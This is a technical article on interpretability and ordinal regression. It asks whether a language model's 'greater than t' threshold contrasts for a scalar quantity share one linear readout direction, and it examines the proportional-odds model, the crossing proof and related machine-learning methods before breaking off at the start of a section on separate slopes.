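# Continuous Quantities as Families of Threshold Contrasts: When "Greater Than t" Gives One Direction and When It Gives a Curve

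## From yes-or-no concepts to a family of thresholds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To make each prediction, the network computes long vectors of numbers. Much of the research on its inner workings rests on the idea that a concept such as "female" or "French" corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that moving along that direction makes the concept more likely in the model's output. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, nearly all from the preceding two years.

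The best-known mathematical explanations of the hypothesis concern concepts with two values. A scalar quantity S, such as a year, a count, a temperature or a star rating, has many ordered values. We can apply the two-valued theory to S by asking, for each fixed value t, whether S is greater than t. Each of these questions is a yes-or-no concept, so the theory may give it a direction. However, the theory does not determine whether the directions for different t are the same.

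### Activations, scores and log-odds

At each layer the model holds a vector for the context it has read so far. This is the activation, $h$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector of its own, the unembedding vector $u_y$. In the standard set-up, which *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) lays out, the inner product of the final-layer activation with $u_y$ is the token's score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

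$$p(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}.$$

Take the context "The ruler of the kingdom is a", and suppose that the next token is either "king" or "queen". The log-odds of "queen" are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "king". Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen} \mid h)}{p(\text{king} \mid h)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

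If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the log-odds are 0.8, and "queen" gets about 69 per cent of the two words' combined probability. The log-odds depend on the activation only through its inner product with one vector. A readout direction is a vector whose inner product with an activation gives the log-odds of a contrast, up to an additive constant.

A linear probe estimates a readout direction from data. The researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ gives the log-odds of the label. A probe works at any layer, but the identity above holds only at the last. Lee and colleagues emphasize this gap because the theorems below cover the final layer, while experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

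*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) turns the king-and-queen observation into a definition. It specifies a binary concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). The concept has a linear representation among the unembedding vectors if the difference within every pair points in the same direction. That direction then predicts the log-odds within every pair, up to a positive scale factor that may vary from pair to pair.

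Park and colleagues restrict concepts to two values for simplicity. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) later extended the definition to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that pairs of single tokens are too narrow and too ambiguous. No pair of tokens expresses truthfulness, and ("king", "queen") can stand for gender, a change of initial letter, or a step along an ordered scale, from one playing card to the next.

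### The log-odds account

A definition does not explain why the differences should point in the same direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a deliberately simple model of text. In this model, each text depends on $m$ hidden variables $C_1, \dots, C_m$, each equal to 0 or 1. Every full assignment of values $c$ has its own token. For example, the assignments for "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. A context fixes some of the variables and leaves the rest open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The network must learn an activation $h_d$ for each context $d$ and an unembedding vector for each assignment $c$ such that the softmax gives the right probabilities.

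Now pick one concept, $C_i$. Write $u_{c,1}$ and $u_{c,0}$ for the unembedding vectors of the two tokens that share all the other values in $c$ and have $C_i = 1$ and $C_i = 0$. The matching condition is that, for every $c$ and every context $d$ that leaves $C_i$ open, the learned log-odds equal the overall log-odds of the concept:

$$\log \frac{\hat p(c \text{ with } C_i = 1 \mid d)}{\hat p(c \text{ with } C_i = 0 \mid d)} = \log \frac{p(C_i = 1)}{p(C_i = 0)}.$$

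The right-hand side depends only on $i$. A well-trained model meets the condition when the concepts are independent, because a context that fixes royalty then gives no evidence about gender.

Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues is that, under this condition, the differences $u_{c,1} - u_{c,0}$ are parallel for all $c$, after projection onto the space that the activations $h_d$ of those open contexts span. The proof takes a few lines. By the softmax identity, the left-hand side of the condition is $h_d \cdot (u_{c,1} - u_{c,0})$. The condition makes this number the same for every $c$. So if $c$ and $c'$ are two assignments, then for every open context

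$$h_d \cdot \big[(u_{c,1} - u_{c,0}) - (u_{c',1} - u_{c',0})\big] = 0.$$

A vector at right angles to everything in a spanning set has no component in the span. The projections of "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are therefore equal in both length and direction. In this sense, the direction for gender stays the same when the surrounding concepts change.

If $C_i$ is a fifty-fifty concept, the constant is $\log 1 = 0$, so every projected difference is the zero vector. The projected differences are then parallel only in the trivial sense, and the projection has removed whatever separates contexts about women from contexts about men.

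Jiang and colleagues' gradient-descent result partly fills this gap. In a simplified piece of the training problem, where the probability of the wrong value goes towards zero in contexts that fix $C_i$, the full differences converge to one direction without any matching condition. If the activations train too, and all the vectors start at right angles to one another with equal lengths, the displacement between the activations of the two kinds of context converges to the same direction.

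Independence is a strong assumption for real concepts. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues arrange the variables in a graph, where each concept depends directly only on its neighbours, and let the log-odds of $C_i$ vary with its neighbours' values. If $C_i$ has $k$ neighbours, its projected differences lie in a subspace of at most $2^k$ dimensions (their Theorem 10). With no neighbours, the bound is one dimension, as in Theorem 3.

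### Four questions about five values

Let S be the number of stars in a review, from one to five. The threshold contrasts of S are the four questions of whether S is greater than 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| S | S > 1 | S > 2 | S > 3 | S > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the five patterns of answers in the table can occur, because the contrasts are nested. A yes at one threshold implies a yes at every lower one. Four independent yes-or-no variables would allow sixteen patterns. In general, $K$ values give $K - 1$ contrasts, and only $K$ of the $2^{K-1}$ patterns can occur. That fraction shrinks quickly as $K$ grows. With ten thresholds, only 11 of 1,024 patterns are possible.

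The contrasts therefore cannot be independent. Take thresholds $t < t'$, and suppose that neither question has a certain answer. Since $S > t'$ implies $S > t$, the probability of both is $P(S > t')$. Independence would make it $P(S > t')\,P(S > t)$, which is smaller. The covariance is $P(S > t')\,[1 - P(S > t)]$, which is positive whatever the distribution of $S$. If all five ratings are equally common, the correlation between "more than 2" and "more than 3" is 0.67, and even between "more than 1" and "more than 4" it is 0.25.

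So the clearest justification for Theorem 3, which covers jointly independent concepts, never applies to two thresholds on one scale. A similar problem arises in the framework of Park and colleagues. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output, and they require separable concepts to be orthogonal. In their own example, English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. Two thresholds on one scale are not separable either, since no rating is above 3 but not above 2, so the orthogonality requirement does not apply to them.

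Jiang and colleagues used simulations to test what happens to linearity when combinations are missing. They sampled binary variables from random graphs, trained small models to fill in masked values, and measured the average cosine similarity between the differences for one concept (1 means exactly parallel). With every combination present and three to seven variables, the similarity among unembedding differences was between 0.97 and 1.00. When they kept only a random subset of the combinations, the unembedding differences still averaged 0.95 with ten variables and 0.90 with twelve, but the activation differences averaged only 0.78 and 0.55. Missing contexts explain little of the drop in activation similarity, because ten-variable models with incomplete contexts but no forbidden combinations kept similarities of 0.92 to 0.95.

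Jiang and colleagues describe linearity as robust to these changes, which seems accurate for the unembedding vectors but overstated for the activations. They suggest that the drop may come partly from too little training and partly from the extra zero probabilities. The second cause is more worrying for a scalar quantity, because nestedness consists of zero probabilities. The simulation also differs in kind from a nested scale, since random deletion can leave a concept with several surviving pairs of assignments, while nestedness leaves exactly one, as the next count shows. This matters because the similarity score is an average over comparisons between such pairs.

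### Parallel across contexts, free across thresholds

Only the rows for 3 and 4 in the table differ solely in the answer to "S > 3". Changing any other answer in both rows makes at least one of them impossible. Likewise, the only counterfactual pair within S for each threshold t is the neighbouring values t and t + 1. If the thresholds are the only concepts in the model, Theorem 3's conclusion that the differences are parallel for all $c$ therefore amounts to a single difference being parallel to itself.

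Theorem 10, which allows for dependence, does not help much. For any distribution of S, the thresholds form a chain, meaning that once the answer at t is known, the answers below it give no further information about those above. An interior threshold therefore has two neighbours, and the theorem's bound for its differences is $2^2 = 4$ dimensions. But one of the four patterns of neighbouring answers is impossible and two already determine the answer at t, so the log-odds the theorem needs are undefined or infinite for those three. In the remaining pattern, S is above t − 1 but not above t + 1, so it equals t or t + 1, and the log-odds are finite. These are the adjacent log-odds, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two neighbouring values. Cumulative log-odds instead compare all the values above t with all the values at or below t.

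The theorem has nothing to compare until we add a concept unrelated to S, such as language. Suppose the number words appear in both English and French, and that language is independent of the number. The account can then explain why "four" minus "three" is parallel to "quatre" minus "trois", but it does not determine whether "four" minus "three" is parallel to "five" minus "four".

A small construction, worked here, makes the freedom explicit. Choose any four vectors $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4$ and a vector $v$ for language. Give the word for the value $s$ the unembedding vector

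$$u_{s,\ell} = a_1 + \dots + a_{s-1} + \ell v,$$

with $\ell = 0$ for English and $\ell = 1$ for French. Subtract neighbours and everything cancels except one term: $u_{t+1,\ell} - u_{t,\ell} = a_t$ in both languages. Each threshold's difference is parallel across languages, exactly, and the four vectors can still point anywhere. Set them all equal and the five English words lie on a straight line. Set them at right angles and every threshold has a dimension to itself.

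Jiang and colleagues report that in their simulations the directions of different concepts came out nearly orthogonal, whatever the dependencies between them. This shows that moderate dependence need not pull directions together, but it is hard to conclude that the data would push thresholds towards right angles too. In the simulations, the probability of each variable given the ones it depended on was always between 0.3 and 0.7. In a nested family, some of these conditional probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, because the answer to one question can logically imply the answer to another.

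### Readout directions and step directions

"The direction of S at threshold t" can mean either a readout direction or a step direction. The readout direction $w_t$ is the weight vector in the cumulative log-odds, $\log [P(S > t)/P(S \le t)] = w_t \cdot h + b_t$, and shows which changes in the activation $h$ affect the answer to "is S greater than t?" A step direction is a displacement between the representations of two neighbouring values, for instance from the average activation of contexts with S = t to that of contexts with S = t + 1, and shows how the activations actually move as S rises.

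Park and colleagues distinguish the corresponding notions for binary concepts. In addition to the direction among unembedding vectors, they define one among activations, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that the two directions for a given concept have a positive inner product, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The directions coincide only under a specially chosen inner product.

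An example in the plane shows how much the readout directions can differ from the steps between average activations. Suppose the averages for the five ratings lie on a zigzag, at (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 0), and the log-odds of "S > t" depend only on the horizontal coordinate x, say as $4(x - t - \tfrac12)$. Every threshold then has the same readout direction, to the right, and only the cut-off moves. The steps from one average to the next alternate between (1, 1) and (1, −1), so neighbouring steps are at right angles.

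Readout directions can also differ when the steps are identical. Suppose the averages lie on a straight line, at (1, 0) to (5, 0), so that all four steps are the same. Suppose also that near the top of the scale, the same small error is added to both coordinates. A good probe for "S > 4" cancels the error by subtracting the vertical coordinate from the horizontal one, so its readout direction points down and to the right. Near the bottom there is no error to cancel, and the readout direction for "S > 1" is horizontal. We therefore can't infer readout directions from step directions, or step directions from readout directions.

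At the output layer, the difference between the unembedding vectors for t and t + 1 is a step among tokens, and its inner product with an activation gives the adjacent log-odds of those two tokens. This inner product generally does not give the cumulative log-odds, which require first adding up the probabilities of many tokens.

A common estimator falls between the two notions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the usual recipe for a binary concept, which subtracts the mean activation of the negative class from that of the positive class. For a threshold contrast, the classes are "all values above t" and "all values at or below t", so the result mixes every step on the scale. The definition implies that the step at t gets weight 1, a step at $k > t$ gets weight $P(S > k \mid S > t)$, and a step at $k < t$ gets weight $P(S \le k \mid S \le t)$. If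 the five ratings are equally common and the four steps are equally long and all at right angles to each other, the difference-of-means directions for "S > 2" and "S > 3" still have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and those for the two extreme thresholds have 0.67. High similarity between such directions is therefore weak evidence that the steps are aligned.

Cosines can also mislead. Park and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors and a compensating map to the activations without changing any output probability. Such a change can turn a right angle into almost any other angle, but parallel vectors stay parallel. Whether thresholds share a direction, up to positive scaling, is therefore a well-posed question about the model, but the angle between thresholds that don't share one depends on the inner product.

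*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives every yes-or-no attribute its own direction and cut-off. A family of thresholds can fit this scheme either with one direction and many cut-offs or with many directions. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) provides some evidence that this varies in actual models. It compares the average activations for successive values of several ordered quantities in three open-weight models. For the column number in a table, a single dimension accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. For the order of magnitude of a number, it took four or five dimensions to account for that much, and the averages showed no clear progression from low to high, even though a linear probe could partly recover the quantity.

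Under the shared-direction position, the same readout works for every threshold and only the intercept changes. The exact form of this position is the proportional-odds model. Under the separate-directions position, each threshold has its own readout. The curve position is about steps, which form a bending path of values when laid end to end as S rises. The zigzag shows that someone can accept both the curve and a shared readout.

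## The case for one shared direction: proportional odds

A film critic might form an overall opinion on a continuous scale and convert it to a rating of one to five stars using four fixed cut-offs. The four "greater than t" questions then all concern the same opinion and differ only in the cut-off. If the opinion is a linear function of the activation plus noise, every threshold has the same readout direction.

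### A hidden score with fixed cutpoints

Let $Z$ be the hidden score for a context with activation $h$, and suppose that

$$Z = w \cdot h + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same distribution for every $h$. We take this to be the standard logistic distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Its variance is $\pi^2/3$. As Williams and Quiroz (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models*, explain, the hidden score has no unit of its own, and fixing the variance of the noise supplies one.

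Now choose cutpoints $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$, and let S exceed $t$ exactly when $Z$ exceeds $\theta_t$. Since $1 - \sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$,

$$P(S > t \mid h) = P(\varepsilon > \theta_t - w \cdot h) = \sigma(w \cdot h - \theta_t).$$

The log-odds function undoes $\sigma$, so the cumulative log-odds are

$$\log \frac{P(S > t \mid h)}{P(S \le t \mid h)} = w \cdot h - \theta_t.$$

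The threshold appears only in the constant. In the earlier notation, $w_t = w$ for every $t$, and the intercept $b_t$ is $-\theta_t$.

For example, suppose a quantity has four values, with cutpoints at −1, 1 and 3, and the activation changes so that $w \cdot h$ rises from 0 to 1.

| Contrast | Probability at $w \cdot h = 0$ | Probability at $w \cdot h = 1$ | Odds at 0 | Odds at 1 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
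| S > 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 2.718 | 7.389 | $e$ |
| S > 2 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 1.000 | $e$ |
| S > 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.050 | 0.135 | $e$ |

The three probabilities rise by different amounts (0.150, 0.231 and 0.072), but the odds all grow by the same factor, $e \approx 2.718$. This is why Peter McCullagh named the model "proportional odds" in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980). Snell published an early version in 1964, but in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020), Tutz and Berger credit McCullagh with popularizing the model, which they call probably the most widely used regression model for ordered outcomes.

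Williams and Quiroz illustrate the proportional odds model with the early flights of the US space shuttle. The outcome is the number of times hot gas damaged a flight's booster seals, grouped as none, one or two, and three or more. They fitted the model to 23 flights before the Challenger disaster, with launch date and temperature as predictors. Each extra degree Fahrenheit multiplies the odds of any damage, and the odds of three or more incidents, by the same 0.841. For the Challenger launch, at 31 degrees, the fitted model gives a 99.96 per cent probability of three or more incidents. The previous coldest launch had been at 53 degrees, so this figure depends on the same slope holding far outside the data.

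We don't have to believe in the hidden score to use the model. Williams and Quiroz note that some statisticians prefer to treat it as a model of the probabilities alone, which doesn't change the calculations. That interpretation suits a language model, where the activation for a given context is a fixed vector and $\varepsilon$ stands for whatever about S the activation doesn't determine.

The thresholds share a direction even if the noise isn't logistic. If the noise has some other distribution function $G$, the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1 - G(\theta_t - w \cdot h)$, which still depends on the activation only through $w \cdot h$. The log-odds may then be a curved function of $w \cdot h$, but at every threshold they rise fastest along $w$. Logistic noise makes the log-odds linear in $w \cdot h$, which matters because a linear probe assumes linear log-odds.

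### Changing the units of S

The threshold contrasts don't depend on the spacing between values of S, so it doesn't matter whether the gap between four stars and five is as large as the gap between one star and two. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function and relabel the values of S as $S' = g(S)$. Then $S' > g(t)$ exactly when $S > t$. Since these are the same event, they have the same log-odds, $w \cdot h - \theta_t$, at every activation, and both $w$ and the cutpoint $\theta_t$ stay the same. If $g$ is strictly decreasing, every "greater than" becomes "less than" and the direction becomes $-w$. Merging neighbouring values removes some thresholds and leaves the readouts for the others unchanged.

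Ordinary linear regression lacks this property. Suppose activations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) correspond to S = 1, 2 and 3. The formula $S = 1 + x + y$ fits exactly, so the regression direction is (1, 1). If we relabel the top value as 10, the exact fit becomes $1 + x + 8y$ and the direction rotates by 38 degrees to (1, 8), although the order of the values is the same. Regressing the year on activations may therefore give a different direction from regressing the logarithm of the year.

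When S is continuous, the cutpoints become an increasing function $\theta(t)$, and the proportional-odds model is equivalent to

$$\theta(S) = w \cdot h + \varepsilon.$$

In other words, S is linear in the activation on some scale, with logistic noise of constant spread. We don't need to know that scale in advance, because fitting the cutpoints finds it.

If the thresholds share a direction, it depends on the order of the values and not on the numbers we assign to them. This invariance is not evidence that they share one, because separate readouts would also be unchanged by relabelling, since each belongs to its own yes-or-no question.

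### Why straight log-odds must be parallel

The strongest argument for a shared readout assumes only coherence, not a hidden score. Coherence requires that the probability of exceeding a higher threshold is never larger than the probability of exceeding a lower one.

Suppose that for every threshold the cumulative log-odds are exactly affine in $h$ (linear plus a constant) over the whole space:

$$\ell_t(h) = w_t \cdot h + b_t \quad \text{for all } h.$$

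Take two thresholds $t < t'$. Log-odds rise with probability, so coherence requires $\ell_t(h) \ge \ell_{t'}(h)$ everywhere. Write $v = w_t - w_{t'}$. Then

$$v \cdot h + (b_t - b_{t'}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } h.$$

Suppose $v$ is not zero, and let $h = -\lambda v$. The left-hand side is then $-\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 + (b_t - b_{t'})$, which is negative when $\lambda > (b_t - b_{t'})/\lVert v \rVert^2$. This contradicts the requirement, so $v = 0$ and the two slope vectors are equal. The same holds for every pair of thresholds. Conversely, if the slopes are equal and the intercepts fall as $t$ rises, the thresholds are coherent at every $h$.

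Even a small angle between readout directions can lead to a negative probability. Suppose that, in the plane, the log-odds of "S > 1" are $x + 1$ and those of "S > 2" are $x + 0.1y - 1$. The readout directions are less than six degrees apart, and the two functions cross where $y = 20$. At the point (0, 30), the probability that S exceeds 1 is 0.731 and the probability that it exceeds 2 is 0.881, so the probability that S equals 2 would have to be −0.150.

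The proof shows that the slope vectors have equal lengths as well as a shared direction. A shared direction alone would allow each threshold its own positive scale factor. For example, log-odds of $x + 1$ and $2x - 1$ have the same direction but different slopes, so they cross at $x = 2$.

Peyhardi, Trottier and Guédon (2014) give a version of this result for a single predictor in *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data*. If the predictor can take any real value, the lines must be parallel. If it can take only positive values, like a dose, the slopes can differ as long as the lines spread apart as the dose grows. *Penalized polytomous ordinal logistic regression using cumulative logits* (2018) also says that separate slopes can work over a narrow range of predictors, but that avoiding them is safer. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021)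 warns that separate slopes can give a patient a higher estimated risk of reaching a category than of reaching the one below it.

So two of the argument's premises could fail for a language model. The log-odds might be only approximately straight, or they might be straight only over the region that the activations occupy. In the tilted example, no incoherence would appear among activations with $y$ below 20. Halving the tilt would move the crossing from $y = 20$ to $y = 40$.

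### Walker's contradiction

When the proportional odds model fits poorly, some statisticians give each threshold its own slope, which makes the model a generalized ordered logit. Walker (2016), in *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models*, argues that this contradicts the model's latent variable, even when no probability is negative.

He assumes that the cutpoints divide the latent scale into non-overlapping intervals that cover it completely, so each value of the latent variable belongs to exactly one category. He also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every observation and can take any real value. He proves that the separate-slopes model can satisfy both assumptions without contradiction only if it is equivalent to the proportional-odds model.

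Separate slopes require separate hidden scores, $Z_t = w_t \cdot h + \varepsilon$, which share the same noise. At an activation where $w_1 \cdot h$ and $w_2 \cdot h$ differ, some noise draws put $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ on opposite sides of the same cutpoint, because the noise can take any value. The two scores then give different categories, so S is undefined.

Walker's simulation shows this happening when slopes differ only slightly. The cutpoints are −0.5 and 0.5. One predictor ranges from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at both thresholds. The other is a yes-or-no predictor whose slope is 0.05 at one threshold and 0.10 at the other. In the run he prints, 14 of 1,000 observations belong to no category. One of them has scores of −0.511 and −0.461, which fall on either side of the lower cutpoint. Every one of 10,000 repetitions produced some undefined observations, at most a little over 3 per cent of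 the sample.

However, any valid family of conditional distributions has a latent representation. Write $F(s \mid h)$ for $P(S \le s \mid h)$, draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of $h$, and set

$$S = F^{-1}(U \mid h),$$

meaning the smallest value $s$ for which $F(s \mid h) \ge U$. Then $S \le s$ exactly when $U \le F(s \mid h)$, which happens with probability $F(s \mid h)$. Each draw gives one value of S, with the right probabilities. The construction only needs $F(s \mid h)$ to be a proper distribution function that never falls as $s$ rises, and that is coherence.

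In Walker's own simulation, when the yes-or-no predictor is 1 and the other predictor is 0, the model's cumulative probabilities are $\sigma(-0.55) = 0.366$ and $\sigma(0.40) = 0.599$. The three categories therefore have probabilities of 0.366, 0.233 and 0.401, which form a valid distribution. The cumulative probabilities stay in order for every combination of predictors in the simulation. The undefined cases arise because the procedure requires two different scores to agree.

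Walker anticipates a reply of this kind. Peterson and Harrell, who introduced a model with partly separate slopes in 1990, had simulated it by seeing which interval a uniform draw falls into. He objects that converting the draw to log-odds brings back a logistic variable that can take any real value, so his theorem applies again. But the theorem also needs fixed cutpoints. Set $\varepsilon = \log[U/(1 - U)]$, which is standard logistic and independent of $h$. In the separate-slopes model, $S \le t$ exactly when

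$$\varepsilon \le \theta_t - w_t \cdot h.$$

The right-hand sides act as cutpoints that move with $h$. While they remain in order, each value of $\varepsilon$ falls into exactly one interval. Walker rejects cutpoints that vary linearly with the predictors because they are equivalent to separate slopes. This equivalence seems to count in favour of both, since the outcome is well defined wherever the moving cutpoints are in order.

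His theorem rules out one mechanism, in which noise independent of $h$ is added to a single score and the result is compared with fixed cutpoints. That is a setback for anyone who hopes to find an internal "amount of S" in a language model that can be read off against fixed cutpoints. But the theorem doesn't show that the probabilities are incoherent. Showing that requires the crossing proof, which relies on an unbounded space.

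Tutz and Berger report that the proportional-odds model often fits real data poorly. They analyse a survey in which 2,225 people in the Naples area rated how safe they felt in the streets on a ten-point scale. Letting the predictors widen or narrow the gaps between cutpoints added nine parameters and reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 49.3, far more than chance would explain. Giving each threshold its own slopes added another 63 parameters and reduced the deviance by a further 73.9, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$). Tutz and Berger conclude that fully separate slopes are usually unnecessary. But the model with adjustable gaps does not give one shared direction either, because a predictor's effect changes steadily from one threshold to the next.

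### Shared slopes in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have built the shared slope into neural networks, partly to prevent crossings. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019) introduced CORAL, a method that predicts an ordered label through a set of "greater than" classifiers. The classifiers share one weight vector on the network's last hidden layer, but each has its own constant, or bias. According to the paper, the shared weights make the probability curves horizontal shifts of one another, so they don't intersect as they would with separate weights.

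CORAL does not force the biases into the right order. A theorem in the paper shows that training does so anyway, and for equally weighted examples a short argument, worked here, gives the reason. Each bias $b_t$ affects only the loss for its own question. At the minimum of the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to $b_t$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b_t) = N_t,$$

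where $N_t$ is the number of training examples with $S > t$. This number cannot rise with $t$, and the left-hand side increases with $b_t$. Therefore $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_{K-1}$.

*Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021), which introduces a rival method called CORN, objects that weight sharing may severely limit what the network can express. CORN trains each classifier only on the examples that passed the previous threshold, then multiplies the conditional probabilities. As *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) explains, no factor exceeds 1, so the product cannot increase from one threshold to the next, whatever the weights. This is consistent with the crossing proof, because the log-odds of such a product are generally not affine in the last hidden layer. A designer who wants coherent probabilities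 for every input must therefore choose between separate weights and cumulative log-odds that are affine in that layer.

These networks learn the activations together with the readout, so the earlier layers can arrange the activations to suit a shared slope. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) is closer to a probe because it fits a cumulative head to the hidden states of a frozen network. The head, for which the paper cites McCullagh and CORAL, uses four learned thresholds to grade the safety of content on five ordered levels. The final risk score is the average of the level numbers, 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which the cumulative model does not.

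Reward models offer a larger test. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, and developers train it on human comparisons between pairs of responses. Annotators often say how much better one response is, and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat these grades as an ordered outcome with seven levels, from −3 to +3. They replace the language model's output layer with a single layer that gives one number, the reward. If $h$ and $h'$ are the final activations for the two responses, the reward difference is $w \cdot (h - h')$, and the model for the grade is

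$$P(\text{grade} > k) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - h') - \theta_k\big).$$

All six thresholds share one vector $w$. The most successful version makes the thresholds symmetric around zero, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the grade. It had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations of language model, training set and benchmark. On 448 test comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Conventionally trained reward models with thresholds added afterwards predicted the exact grade at most 16.1 per cent of the time.

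These results show that the proportional-odds form is useful, but not that separate directions would be worse, because none of the competing methods gives each threshold its own weight vector. Another experiment fits the invariance argument better. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training grades by one level, the average score on one benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 with clean labels, even when the shift affected every grade. They say the thresholds absorb the bias. We should expect this if all the grades move the same way, since relabelling an ordered scale changes the cutpoints but not the direction.

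Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the same model for a different purpose. They ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a language model answers different prompts about the same case. The cases involve a patient who may need a test for kidney disease, a player who may be the werewolf in a party game, and an experiment in social science. For each case they collect 16 responses, including two judgments on five-point scales. If $z$ is the degree of belief, their formula for a five-point judgment is equivalent to

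$$P(\text{answer} > k \mid z) = \sigma\big(\beta \log\tfrac{z}{1-z} - \theta_k\big), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

This is the proportional-odds model with the log-odds of the belief as its only predictor. For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of cases. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a flexible curve instead of the logistic formula, gave no detectable improvement.

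This is good evidence that one number can summarize a lot of behaviour, but weaker evidence about directions. Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ from the model's answers without looking at its activations, so $z$ could be a strongly curved function of $h$. Their unknowns are also all yes-or-no events, which a single probability naturally summarizes, while a year or a count can be uncertain in more ways.

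### What the shared-slope view predicts for activations

If proportional odds holds for S at some layer, separate linear probes for "S > 1", "S > 2" and so on should have the same weight vector $w$, apart from estimation error, with intercepts that fall as the threshold rises. Moving an activation $h$ by $\delta$ should multiply the odds at every threshold by $e^{w \cdot \delta}$, so moving it at right angles to $w$ should leave the odds unchanged. Once we know $w \cdot h$, nothing else in the activation should help predict S.

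The view says much less about step directions, but it does constrain them. Write $\eta = w \cdot h$. For neighbouring values away from the ends of the scale, subtracting cumulative probabilities and simplifying gives

$$\frac{P(S = s + 1 \mid h)}{P(S = s \mid h)} = C_s \, \frac{1 + e^{\eta - \theta_{s-1}}}{1 + e^{\eta - \theta_{s+1}}},$$

where $C_s$ is a positive constant. Since $\theta_{s-1} < \theta_{s+1}$, the ratio increases with $\eta$, and the same is true at the ends. By Bayes' rule, the activations of contexts with S = s + 1 are distributed like those of contexts with S = s, reweighted in proportion to this ratio. Reweighting by an increasing function of $\eta$ raises the average of $\eta$. So if $\mu_s$ is the average activation for contexts with S = s, and $\eta$ varies at all among them,

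$$w \cdot (\mu_{s+1} - \mu_s) > 0.$$

Every step between averages must therefore make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the shared readout $w$, which means that each step moves forward along $w$. The averages can zigzag or bend by any amount in other directions.

Under proportional odds, $w \cdot h$ fixes the entire distribution of S, both its centre and its spread. Suppose one context establishes that a company was founded in 1950, and another suggests only that it was founded around the middle of the century. The median year could be 1950 in both. For a finely graded S, proportional odds would then require the two distributions to be identical, so a language model that gives a narrow distribution in the first context and a wide one in the second cannot satisfy it.

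## The case for a separate direction at each threshold

For the two contexts that share a median founding year of 1950, suppose the log-odds that the year is later than $t$ are $(1950 - t)/s$, where the spread $s$ is 15 years in the vague context and 2 years in the precise one.

| Contrast | Probability, vague context | Probability, precise context | Log-odds, vague | Log-odds, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
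| After 1940 | 0.661 | 0.993 | 0.67 | 5 |
| After 1950 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1960 | 0.339 | 0.007 | −0.67 | −5 |

Let $\delta$ be the displacement from the vague context's activation to the precise one's. If the log-odds at each threshold are linear in the activation with slope $w_t$, then $w_{1940} \cdot \delta$ is positive, $w_{1950} \cdot \delta$ is zero and $w_{1960} \cdot \delta$ is negative. A single vector can't give all three signs, even if each threshold scales it by its own positive factor. So if a model's activations linearly determine both which year is most likely and how certain that year is, the thresholds need more than one readout direction.

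### A slope vector for every threshold

The generalized ordered logit model gives each threshold its own slope vector:

$$\log \frac{P(S > t \mid h)}{P(S \le t \mid h)} = w_t \cdot h + b_t.$$

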